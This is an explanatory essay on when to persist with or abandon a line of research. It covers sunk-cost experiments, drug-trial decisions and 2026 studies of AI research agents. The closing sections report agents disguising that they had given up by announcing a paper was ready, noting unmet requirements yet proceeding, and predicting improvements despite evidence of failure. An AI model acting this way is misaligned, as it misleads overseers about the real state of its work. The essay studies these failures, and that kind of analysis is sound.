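### Judging one decision or the whole portfolio

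Suppose four of the six researchers are working on the crude check and two on the internals, and one of those two moves to the crude check. That researcher's chance of success rises from 15% to 30%, but the group's falls from 66.1% to 64.4%. A grader judging the researcher's own prospects would approve of the move, but not one judging the portfolio, meaning the group's whole set of projects. Graders therefore have to specify which they are judging, and to judge the portfolio they also have to know what everyone else was doing.

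A good portfolio can also contain badly made decisions. The last person working on the internals might be there only because they can't bear to waste four months of work. Their persistence helps the group by accident, and the same error may help nobody next time. A supervisor can't tell from a portfolio score whether to trust that person's judgment.

The distinction matters more for research agents because an operator can run many copies of one model. Given the same evidence and instructions, the copies are likely to make similar estimates, and if all six choose the crude check, the group is back at 59.1%.

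The copies may also all stop at the same point. In the earlier example, copies that start from a 30% chance and share their results will all drop the internals after the fourth failure. If one member starts from 60% instead, it will continue until the tenth, which cuts the share of workable lines the group abandons from 41% to 11%. With the example's numbers, the extra attempts aren't worth the effort, but they become more worthwhile if that member has little else useful to do, as when five others are already working on the crude check.

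Random variation in a model's output will make some copies stop earlier than others, but it doesn't give them different information or blind spots. If fifty copies of the agent that declared drift detectors impossible had all agreed, that would have been much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent researchers.

The operator has one advantage over a scientific community, the ability to assign the work. They can tell two copies to work on the internals until a stated point, without relying on ambition or stubbornness. The record has to include the assignment, because a grader who sees only one copy's log could mistake its obedience for a sunk-cost error.

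## Persisting too long and giving up too soon

People make a sunk-cost error when they continue a project because of the time or money they have already spent on it, though its prospects alone wouldn't justify continuing. Working on something long after others would have quit isn't necessarily an error of this kind. In 1981, when the US Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton argued that to end a project after investing $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) uses this as an example of sunk-cost reasoning. The $1.1 billion was gone whatever Congress decided, so it gave no reason to finish the waterway. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that Denton may have had better reasons, but this was the one he expected to persuade people.

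### When past spending is a sound reason to continue

One way to detect the error is to imagine a newcomer taking over the project with its code, its data and everything the researcher has learned. If the newcomer should stop, the researcher usually should too, and if the newcomer should continue, the past work must have produced something useful.

After four failures on the drift detector, another month's attempt would have returned the equivalent of 0.90 months of work on average, so the researcher should have stopped. But if the four months had taught them to run an attempt in half the time, the next one would have taken half a month for the same average return, and they should have continued. The same reasoning applies to a four-week experiment with one week left, because without that last week the researcher may learn nothing from the first three.

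The newcomer test misses one sound reason to persist, which is to protect one's reputation. A researcher who promised colleagues a detector and drops joint projects whenever the odds get worse may find that nobody wants to work with them. Avoiding that future harm is part of the continuation value, but a newcomer who made no promise wouldn't face it.

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue that it is often rational to take account of sunk costs. One reason they give is that past spending can leave too little money or time to start anything else, which makes the alternatives worth less. It can also indicate how close a project is to success. For example, someone who has waited 25 minutes for a bus that runs every half hour has more reason to keep waiting than someone who has just arrived.

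Suppose instead that the detector is like the bus. It again has a 30% chance of being workable, but a workable line always succeeds within six months, with each month equally likely. A month still costs 1 and a success is still worth 30.

| Failures so far | Chance that the line is workable | Expected payoff of next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 26.3% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 1.67 |
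| 3 | 17.6% | 1.76 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 1.88 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0% | 0 |

Each failure lowers the researcher's confidence in the line but raises the chance that the next month's work will succeed. After a sixth failure, there is no reason to continue. Starting a sixth month with only a 7% chance that the line is workable is not a sunk-cost error, though a reviewer might mistake it for one.

So if people who have spent more are more likely to continue, they may or may not be making a mistake. The economists' argument doesn't settle this, because people could have a good reason to continue and still be acting on a bad one. To find out, experimenters have to vary past spending while keeping the prospects the same.

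### What the experiments found

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they ran an airline that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students read that the company hadn't started such a plane, and that an employee had proposed spending its last $1 million of research funds on one. Only 10 of them (17%) agreed to fund it.

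Some of the difference may be reasonable, since a plane that is 90% complete is more likely to fly than one that an employee has just suggested. But when Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average estimates were fairly close, at 41% for the nearly finished plane and 34% for the proposed one. Arkes and Blumer attribute the higher figure to the sunk cost itself. If they are right, a researcher can follow the stopping rule perfectly and still make the error, because the months already spent on the project have raised the researcher's estimate of $p$.

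Sunk costs can also put people off a good new investment. In another scenario, a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's press very cheaply. In both versions, this press was 50% faster than the company's own. Of the students told that the company had just bought new delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press, compared with 53% of those told that it had just bought a new press. Arkes and Blumer think people don't want to look wasteful. A researcher who has just finished training a classifier might resist switching to the crude check for the same reason.

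Their other famous results are weaker. They asked students to imagine having paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more, both on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when a different group imagined winning both trips as prizes, 44 of 86 chose the one worth $100. Those students had no sunk cost, so the first group may have just assumed that the more expensive trip was better.

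In the theatre experiment, Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets at one of three randomly assigned prices: the full $15, $2 off or $7 off. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discounted groups. The result was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 discount, and by the second half of the season the groups no longer differed significantly.

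*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports a cleaner test. Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. Neither remaining costs nor future information could justify refusing, yet 23% kept the lottery they had earned. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. This suggests that the error is real, but that most people avoid it when the better option is obvious, which it seldom is in research.

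Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested whether being responsible for a decision affects how much more people spend on it. The participants were 240 business students playing a company executive. Some chose which of two product lines would get $10 million of research money, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They all then learned how the two lines had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. When the chosen line had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it $13.1 million on average, and those who had read about somebody else's choice gave it $9.4 million. When it had done well, the averages were $9.2 million and $8.4 million.

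A struggling product may need more money, so giving it more isn't necessarily a mistake. But people who had made the bad choice themselves gave $3.7 million more than people who had inherited it, although both groups faced the same prospects and the same past spending. The size of the sunk cost therefore can't explain the gap. Staw attributed it to self-justification, meaning that people invest more to show that they were right the first time. Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment.

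Other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. In a replication published in Economics and Business Review (2021), Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers gave Staw's task to 365 Polish speakers and found no effect of responsibility. Participants gave more to whichever product was doing better. The replication left out a step in which participants justified their first decision in writing, which could matter a good deal if Staw's explanation is right. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists this failure and one mixed result, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

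In a 2012 meta-analysis of decades of such research, Dustin Sleesman, Donald Conlon, Gerry McNamara and Jonathan Miles found that sunk costs and responsibility for the original decision were both associated with more escalation on average. That average depends on which studies journals chose to publish, and it can hide differences between kinds of experiment. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, cited by Białek and colleagues, found the usual sunk-cost effect in imaginary scenarios but the reverse in a behavioural task with the same participants. A supervisor can reasonably expect some researchers to make the sunk-cost error, but can't reliably estimate how often from these experiments.

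### Drug companies with little else to develop

Drug companies decide whether to persist or give up with millions of dollars at stake. A new drug goes through a small Phase I trial, which mainly tests safety, then a larger Phase II trial, which also tests whether the drug works, and then a very large Phase III trial. The company can stop after any of them. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002 and compared large companies with small ones, which had revenues of no more than $30 million, no drugs on the market and often only one in trials.

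Guedj and Scharfstein describe the decision with a simple rule. Let $p$ be the chance that the next trial succeeds, $X$ the payoff if it does, $I$ the cost of the trial and $A$ what the drug is worth if the company stops now. The company's owners should want to continue when

$$pX-I\ge A.$$

A manager may also gain something personally from continuing, such as keeping their job. If that gain is worth $b$, the manager will continue when

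$$pX-I+b\ge A.$$

At a company with many drugs, senior managers choose among them and have no special stake in any one. At a company with a single drug, abandoning it may mean closing the company, so $b$ is large. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected small companies to push weak drugs forward, especially if they had enough cash to do so without persuading outside investors to fund them.

| Type of company | Drugs that entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
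|---|---|---|
| Large | 63 of 139 (45%) | 22 of 63 (35%) |
| Small, with little cash | 28 of 55 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Small, with ample cash | 31 of 41 (76%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

The results match the prediction. In Phase II trials, tumours shrank in 12% of the large companies' patients and 6% of the small companies' patients. Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that the small companies were pursuing potentially more valuable drugs, which might have justified accepting worse odds. The small companies' drugs were no more novel on average, and the few that reached the market earned less over their first three years.

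However, the cash-rich small companies probably also started with worse drugs. Pushing extra weak drugs into Phase II lowers the success rate there, but it doesn't stop the good ones from succeeding. If all three groups had started with equally good drugs, the cash-rich small companies should have got at least as large a share of them to Phase III as the other groups did. They got only 1 of 41 to Phase III, or 2%, compared with 13% for the small companies with little cash and 16% for the large ones. Advancing three quarters of such a poor set still looks like excessive persistence, but reluctance to stop probably explains less of the difference than the table suggests.

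A manager who keeps a hopeless drug going to save their job is thinking about their own future rather than the shareholders', so this wouldn't necessarily be a sunk-cost error. Guedj and Scharfstein also note that $b$ could stand for over-optimism, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Explaining sunk costs helps with neither problem, and better forecasts help only with over-optimism, so a supervisor would have to treat the two differently.

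The comparison also assumes that the large companies decided well. They left 76 drugs out of Phase II for at least two years, and nobody knows how many of the ones they dropped would have worked.

### How people give up too soon

A researcher can give up too soon after a weak test, one that would probably have missed the effect even if it were there. If they treat the test as a fair one, they lower $p$ too far.

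A researcher or an AI agent can also mistake one bad implementation for a bad approach. Suppose all four attempts at the detector used the same data-loading code, and a bug in it scrambled the internal signals, so that no attempt could have succeeded. The four failures would then not be evidence against the approach. The chance that it is workable would still be 30%, not 15%, and the researcher should fix the bug and continue.

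Impatience is harder to identify, because a preference for early results is sometimes sensible. Impatience leads researchers to give up too soon when they judge a line of research by its first few months, even though they knew at the start that they would spend those months building tools.

Pressure to show results acts like a negative value of Guedj and Scharfstein's $b$, the manager's private benefit from continuing. A manager who is blamed for every failed trial but never for dropping a drug has a personal reason to stop even when the company should continue. An employer could reduce this incentive by tolerating some failures, though that also makes it easier to persist too long.

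People who have made one of these errors may become more prone to the other. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester asked 126 managers to imagine reviewing a new airbag sensor whose forecasts missed every target the company had set. Half read that they had previously backed a brake sensor that flopped. The others read that they had advised against launching it and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. The second group was slightly more willing to fund the failing airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. Because every manager read about a previous failure, we can't tell whether the missed opportunity encouraged people or the flop discouraged them. Nickel and colleagues point out that companies often notice a missed opportunity only when a competitor succeeds. If so, managers will learn from flops far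 more often than from missed opportunities.

### Pfizer and GLP-1

Around 1990, Pfizer gave up an early chance to develop a drug that imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that helps the body release insulin. Such drugs, including Ozempic, now treat both diabetes and obesity.

The story comes mainly from Jeffrey Flier of Harvard, who belonged to a startup working on GLP-1 with Pfizer's support. According to quoththeraven's summary of his account in *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades*, human trials sponsored by Pfizer showed that the hormone lowered blood glucose and slowed the emptying of the stomach. But Pfizer didn't want a new injected treatment for diabetes. Flier writes, in text quoted in the online discussion *Pfizer ended up passing on my GLP-1 work back in the early '90s*, that the company gave the team a year to find another way of delivering the hormone. Pfizer then dropped the work. The first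 GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, both injected, were approved in 2005 and 2014 respectively, as Drucker recounts in *The GLP-1 journey*.

The drugs' large earnings today show that somebody could reach the goal, but not that Pfizer's project would have reached it, so they don't prove that this was a blunder. The body breaks down natural GLP-1 within minutes, and the drugs that eventually worked were altered or related molecules that last much longer. A 2024 interview in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery with Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of the drug company Novo Nordisk is titled *How GLP-1 went from being a hard-to-handle hormone to a blockbuster success*. Pfizer might have spent a decade on a version that never became practical. The long wait also reduced the value of any eventual success. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payoff fifteen years away is worth only about a quarter of its face value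 today.

A better criticism is that Pfizer may have stopped because of an untested guess that patients would refuse injections. The trials had gone well, and Pfizer's objection was to the method of delivery. Allowing a year to find another method was reasonable if patients really would refuse injections. But many people with diabetes already injected insulin, and for far less than the cost of a drug trial, Pfizer could have investigated whether they would inject another drug. If it didn't check, dropping a promising approach was premature, whatever happened later.

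Companies also underestimated what success would be worth. ConscienHealth (2025) reports that Lilly, now one of the main makers of these drugs, at first abandoned a patent on GLP-1 for obesity. It attributes the decision to a belief that obesity was "benign". This was a mistake about $R$, the value of success, so more careful estimates of the odds would not have corrected it.

Flier's account is one participant's recollection, published more than thirty years later. To judge the decision properly, a reviewer would also need Pfizer's estimates from the time and a list of the other projects competing for the money.

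### Conditional power and the aducanumab trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, tested it in two Phase III trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with more than 3,200 patients in total. In March 2019 the company stopped both trials for futility, meaning that an interim analysis had found them unlikely to succeed. Seven months later it announced that one of them had succeeded.

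The analysis relied on conditional power. This is the probability that a trial will reach statistical significance by its planned end, given the results so far and an assumption about the results still to come. Let $t$ be the fraction of the data already collected. Let $Z$ be the drug's lead over placebo in that data, measured in standard errors, and let $\theta$ be the lead that a complete trial would show on average if the assumption were true. If the final lead must reach 1.96 standard errors, the conditional power is

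$$\text{CP}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Z\sqrt{t}+\theta(1-t)-1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns the score in brackets into a probability using the normal distribution. The term $Z\sqrt{t}$ is what the existing data contribute to the final result, and $\theta(1-t)$ is what the remaining data should add on average.

A trial's estimated chance of success depends heavily on how the remaining patients are assumed to respond, so a committee could stop or continue on the same data. Suppose a trial was designed to have a 90% chance of success if patients responded as well as the designers hoped, but halfway through the drug is ahead by only half a standard error. If the remaining patients respond like the earlier ones, the trial has a 4% chance of success. If they respond as well as the designers originally hoped, it has a 51% chance.

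Biogen's plan assumed that the drug had the same effect in both trials and projected the remaining results from the two combined. Trials would count as futile if conditional power fell below 20%. Combining the results made sense for trials with identical designs because it gives a less noisy estimate, but the results of the two trials were diverging.

Suppose, using invented figures, that halfway through, the drug is 1.4 standard errors ahead in one trial and 0.6 behind in the other. If each trial continues on its own trend, the first has a 51% chance of success and the second almost none. If the projection uses the average of the two trends, the first trial's chance falls to 17%, and a rule that stops trials with less than a 20% chance would stop both.

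The interim analysis used data collected up to late December 2018. Patients kept attending until the announcement in March, and Biogen changed its view after analysing the larger dataset. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference, but in ENGAGE they had declined 2% more. Biogen attributed the discrepancy to a rule change partway through that allowed more patients to receive the full high dose, which it said had helped EMERGE more because that trial had enrolled its patients later.

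Critics replied that Biogen had found this explanation after seeing the results, and that one success in two identical trials could easily be luck. Most of the outside experts advising the US Food and Drug Administration found the evidence unconvincing in November 2020. The agency still approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. European regulators refused to approve it, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it was abandoning the drug.

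Biogen stopped its trials of aducanumab too soon if the drug works. If it doesn't, the company was right to stop them but then persisted with a failed drug for nearly five more years. Completing the trials might have helped to settle the question, but stopping them left the data incomplete. Even without knowing whether the drug works, a reviewer can criticise the continued use of a combined estimate after the trials' results had begun to diverge.

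Conditional power also leaves out most of what determines whether continuing is worthwhile, so a fixed 20% threshold ignores both the value of success and the harm to patients. A 17% chance of success justifies finishing a trial if success is worth more than about six times the remaining cost, and an effective Alzheimer's drug could be worth far more than that. But continuing also puts patients at risk, and about a third of those on the high dose had brain swelling that showed up on scans.

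### Why stories of persistence can't show how often it pays

GLP-1 is also a famous story of persistence. The Nature Reviews Drug Discovery interview suggests that without Knudsen the drugs might have been a footnote, and a commenter in the discussion of Flier's account adds that, according to Knudsen, Novo Nordisk tried several times to end the project. Readers hear about Knudsen because the drugs worked, while someone who defended an ineffective diabetes drug just as stubbornly is unlikely to be interviewed about it. The story is therefore weak evidence that people should fight for their projects when managers want to stop them.

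This is survivorship bias, drawing conclusions from the cases that survived a selection process while ignoring those that didn't. In the original detector example, 82 out of 100 researchers fail four times in a row. If all 82 ignored the stopping rule and worked for up to eight more months, about 10 would succeed and have impressive stories about refusing to quit, while the other 72 would still fail.

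Now suppose somebody collects 10 such stories without knowing how many people persisted. As before, the table counts all eight months as spent for everyone who persisted and values a success at 30 months of work.

| People who persisted | Successes | Success rate | Average net result, in months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | +7.0 |
| 82 | 10 | 12% | −4.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | −7.7 |

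The 10 stories could be identical in every row, even though persisting was an excellent bet in the first row and a terrible one in the last. The rows differ only in the number of people who failed, which we can't learn from the stories. Collecting more stories doesn't help, because a hundred successes could have come from 200 people or from 10,000.

Stories of regretted abandonment have a similar bias. People tell the story of Pfizer and GLP-1 because other companies carried on and succeeded. When a company drops a drug and nobody else ever makes it work, the decision doesn't become a well-known example of good judgment. Reading either kind of story therefore encourages people to persist, while reading a laboratory's own records, which are full of wasted months, encourages them to quit.

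To estimate how often persistence succeeds, a researcher has to list projects before their outcomes are known. Guedj and Scharfstein did this by starting from every eligible cancer drug they could find in Phase I. The cash-rich small companies in their sample took 31 drugs into Phase II within two years, and one of those drugs reached Phase III in the time allowed. Interviews with only the founders whose drugs reached Phase III would have covered that one drug and missed the other 30.

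Even in a complete list, people who persist may have better reasons than people who quit, such as an encouraging unpublished result. Their success rate would then overestimate the chances of someone considering persisting without such a reason.

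## How AI research agents handle failing approaches

Human researchers seldom keep a complete record of their attempts, but a research agent's log contains every one, including those it dropped after ten minutes. Reviewers therefore don't have to rely on accounts from whoever succeeded. In 2026, several groups studied such logs to see what agents do when an approach fails. They found that some agents gave up too soon, others persisted too long, and sometimes one agent did both in the same run. The logs don't show what a dropped idea would have produced, so reviewers mostly had to judge agents by how well they had tested an idea before dropping it.

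### Dropping the approaches and keeping the paper

The agent that declared drift detectors impossible was part of what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. The agent works on a question from an unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who know the question well, grade its work as they would a conference submission. The study's other question was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits.

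Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of API credit for model calls, and a separate allowance for graphics processors. The graders gave the drift paper 1 out of 6 and the personality paper 2. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the ones the graders had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets, often synthetic or hand-picked, and dropped them when the tests failed. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, so its project became less interesting with every idea it dropped.

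Agents in the pilot runs had committed to an approach too early. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for a separate task) judged that they had explored enough. The instruction made little difference. One agent stopped exploring because six ideas had failed. The other, the personality agent, planned to spend about 42 hours on three methods, but after five hours it disregarded two of them because the first had produced some encouraging results.

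After rejecting six approaches in fourteen hours, the drift agent spent about five days on a weak paper. Ten rounds of AI review all ended in rejection, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both agents also gave too much weight to a lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. In its last self-review, the drift agent objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't establish that the model's internals offer no advantage. Nguyen made a similar complaint about a "huge leap". The agent could have asked a subagent with no memory of the failed work for a new approach, but it rarely used subagents to start again. It finished with 59% of its API credit unspent.

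This agent therefore made both errors, dropping its approaches too soon and then persisting with its negative result for too long. It had no way to abstain, which may explain why it kept revising a paper that its own reviewers rejected, but not why it stopped looking for new approaches with most of its time left.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the drift task with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. This agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, began scaling up a candidate when little was left, and also ended with a negative result. More exploration didn't rescue the project because the agent's tests were still too small to distinguish a bad idea from a weak signal.

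The study covers only two questions and five runs, two of them pilots, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A software fault forced the drift agent to restart its session 14 times, and it lost some context each time. The personality agent restarted only five times and did no better, so the team doubts that the fault mattered much, though this inference rests on only two runs.

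### How often agents change direction

*TraceML* compares AI agents with people on seven competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. The comparison addresses whether agents change direction more or less often than a good researcher would, which a log of one failed project can't show. It uses 430 human histories and two agent systems, Codex and MLEvolve. Codex works on one solution at a time and keeps no record of branches, while MLEvolve builds a tree of solutions and keeps several branches active. Both ran on a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, for twelve hours.

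| | People | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that were pivots | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Returns to an earlier approach | 531 in 5,838 versions (top competitors) | 1 in 658 | 0 in 344 |
| Setbacks from which the score recovered | 79% (top competitors) | 89% | 41% |

People don't necessarily pivot at the right rate, so *TraceML* also checks what happened after each pivot. It scores each of the next three steps +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. People averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve −0.008, so MLEvolve's frequent pivots gained nothing on average. Codex gained about as much from pivoting as people did. It might have been better for Codex to pivot more often, but it might also have pivoted only when it had an unusually good reason.

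The agent figures come from very few runs. Codex had ten runs, and one of them supplied 60% of its steps. Pooling the steps gives Codex a pivot rate of 2.8% instead of 9%. Its six longest runs had rates between 1.6% and 4.8%, while two runs of seven and eight steps had rates of around 60%. Codex rarely pivoted in its long runs, but the 9% figure is imprecise. MLEvolve's 58% comes from only three searches.

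The people also had much more time. Their histories cover days or weeks, during which they could sleep on a problem or read about other methods. Nobody knows how often they would have pivoted in twelve hours, so *TraceML* treats them as a reference, not a control group.

The largest difference between Codex and top competitors is how often they returned to earlier approaches. A version counts as a return if it resembles an earlier version more than the one just before it, with something different in between. Codex made one return, but would have made about 60 at the top competitors' rate. When top competitors returned to an approach, they ended up with a better result than the old version 78% of the time. Codex was good at recovering its score after a setback, but it did so by tuning its current approach. Rarely returning could hurt its results, since the best policy in Wu's model of problems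 of unknown difficulty includes going back to abandoned approaches.

MLEvolve's zero is harder to interpret because *TraceML* follows each path through the tree from the first solution to a final one. If MLEvolve goes back to an old solution and grows a new branch from it, the new path leaves the old one at that point, and the measure doesn't count a return. This limitation doesn't explain Codex's result, although an agent that keeps no record of its branches would have to reconstruct an old approach before it could reopen it.

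### What staying on the task is worth

If agents quit too early, the ones that keep working should do better. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) tested 17 models three times on each of 36 tasks, such as making a program faster or training a small model. Each task starts with a working but poor solution, and the agent has two to twelve hours to improve it.

For most of the speed tasks, the score depends on the agent's running time $m$, the starting program's time $m_B$ and the time $m_R$ of a good solution written by a person:

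$$s=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)}.$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1. In one task, the starting program took 750 milliseconds and the human solution took 100 milliseconds. An agent that stopped on reaching 100 milliseconds would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the time to 18 milliseconds, which scores 0.93, after 44 rounds of changes in about 40 minutes.

Xu and colleagues measure persistence by the average number of steps a model takes and the average time it works. They plot both against the model's average score and report a clear positive correlation, but give no coefficient. Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, and typically took 57 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50 and typically took 12 steps. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration and scored about 0.35.

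The correlation doesn't show that persistence caused the higher scores. A strong model may keep working because it keeps finding improvements, while a weak one may stop because it has run out of ideas. Under this scoring, an agent should also nearly always continue until the deadline approaches, because further improvements usually raise the score and unused time is worth nothing. A researcher who could spend the month on something else has to weigh that alternative too.

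The step count also measures persistence with the task, not with any one approach. An agent that tries twenty approaches and drops nineteen could take as many steps as one that tunes a single approach all day. So the results are compatible with agents dropping ideas quickly, as long as they then try others.

A better test is to make the same model persist for longer. Xu and colleagues reran four models on 25 of the tasks with a different harness, the software that runs a model in a loop. This one instructed the agent to keep optimising and not to submit the first version that worked. MiMo-V2.5 gained 0.20 over its result with the standard harness and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 0.13, but GPT-5.4 lost 0.03. Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's low rank mainly to stopping early, so it should have been among the models that gained most. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so this is still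 a rough test of persistence.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Hunyuan 3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus failed in the opposite way, often working until time ran out without submitting anything. Across the 11 main models, 302 of 1,188 attempts scored zero. On the task with the 750-millisecond program, Qwen also discarded a better result than the one it eventually submitted, because it wrongly believed that the solution broke the rules. More persistence wouldn't have helped there, since Qwen had already succeeded without recognising it.

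### Reopening old negatives

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* looks more closely at how agents treat individual ideas. In August 2026 the company reported 153 runs by 18 models, each run using eight graphics processors. The task was to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. They had no internet access and were instructed never to stop, so they could abandon ideas but not the project.

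| Model | Fewest steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps in the whole run | Length of run, in days | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 | 25% |

Almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas. According to Prime Intellect, they differed in what they did after an idea failed. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after testing one member on one random seed, the number that determines the random parts of a training run. They also treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique called row normalisation because of bugs in how it had scaled the numbers.

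Testing a change with one seed is not enough here because most improvements are small. Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the average loss (the model's prediction error) over eight runs beats the target by 0.00141. It chose that margin so that a result would pass by luck only about one time in a thousand, which implies that the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.001. If an agent compares one run with the change to one run without it, using different seeds, the change will appear to make the loss worse about 29% of the time. With three runs of each, this happens about 17% of the time. An agent that tests ten such changes once each and abandons every one that appears to fail will discard about three good changes.

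The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and retested failed ideas when the rest of the method had changed. Opus 5 went back to tuning one optimiser setting under a new method and set a new record. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that had each made things worse alone, and some of the pairs worked. One idea it retested late in the run saved 31 steps. These models also dropped ideas that had once worked. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, deleted two components behind its previous record after a new technique made them useless.

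Kimi K3 also abandoned one idea well, because it fixed a bug in its own code before judging the method. It tried an optimiser called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the standard method. It then reproduced the fault on a tiny test problem and found that its code was updating one of the optimiser's running averages incorrectly. Fixing this brought the loss down to 3.57, which was still far worse than the standard method, so Kimi dropped SOAP.

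These accounts come from reading the logs, and Prime Intellect doesn't report how often each model returned to a failed idea or how many of those ideas failed again. Returning to failed ideas may have led to the records, or strong models may do everything better. Two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps after 24 hours, so Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were indistinguishable at that point. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were more than 100 steps ahead of those three.

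The company also had to abandon some runs. It started at least three for most models and after about a day continued only the most promising one. Nobody knows whether a run that started slowly would have overtaken it, so the final results favour models that make good early progress.

### When the agent's own mistake looks like a bad idea

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five published papers and removed the successful method from each paper's code, so at least one good idea was known for each task. An agent running on GPT-5 had twelve hours and $10 of API credit to beat the older methods that remained. It did so in only 1 of 15 runs, and resuming the best run on each task with another twelve hours and $10 didn't improve the results.

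In some runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the missing method. One idea was to train a reinforcement-learning system partly on artificial experience from a generative model. The agent described the idea correctly, but its generator never produced any data. The system scored 71, compared with 4,101 in the original paper.

The idea had worked in the original paper, so abandoning it after a score of 71 would have been a mistake. But the agent was also wrong to continue without finding the fault. It kept predicting better results even though the store of artificial data was empty at every checkpoint. It needed to fix the generator, and a reviewer who asked only whether it should have persisted or quit would have missed this.

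In two other runs, agents made opposite errors because they didn't check whether their jobs were running. In one, the agent started three training jobs, took their empty logs as proof that they had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 was monitoring a job that had crashed, and whose log had stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. It looked at the log at least six times that evening and noticed that the time was stuck, but decided that the computer was probably just delaying the output.

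### Whether one cause explains both errors

*Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, attributes early quitting to a lack of motivation. Its developers observed that agents drop an idea after the first negative result, when an experienced researcher would suspect a bug. They contrast this with a cat that tries to open a locked food container for twenty days. They also warn that an agent can hide that it has given up by announcing that it is ready to write the paper, which fits the drift agent well. But these are observations from building a system, not measurements. A lack of motivation also doesn't explain why the drift agent then revised its paper for days, or why Opus 4.5 kept waiting for a dead job.

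Poor diagnosis explains more of the cases. An agent that doesn't find out why something failed can't tell a bad idea from a bad test, so it may drop a good idea or keep working on a broken one. This explanation fits Grok 4.5's bugs, the cancelled jobs and the empty data store. It also fits a finding from *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems. Its testers inspected 64 of 105 submissions from nine agents and found that agents often noticed they hadn't met a requirement, but documented the shortfall or went ahead anyway instead of fixing it.

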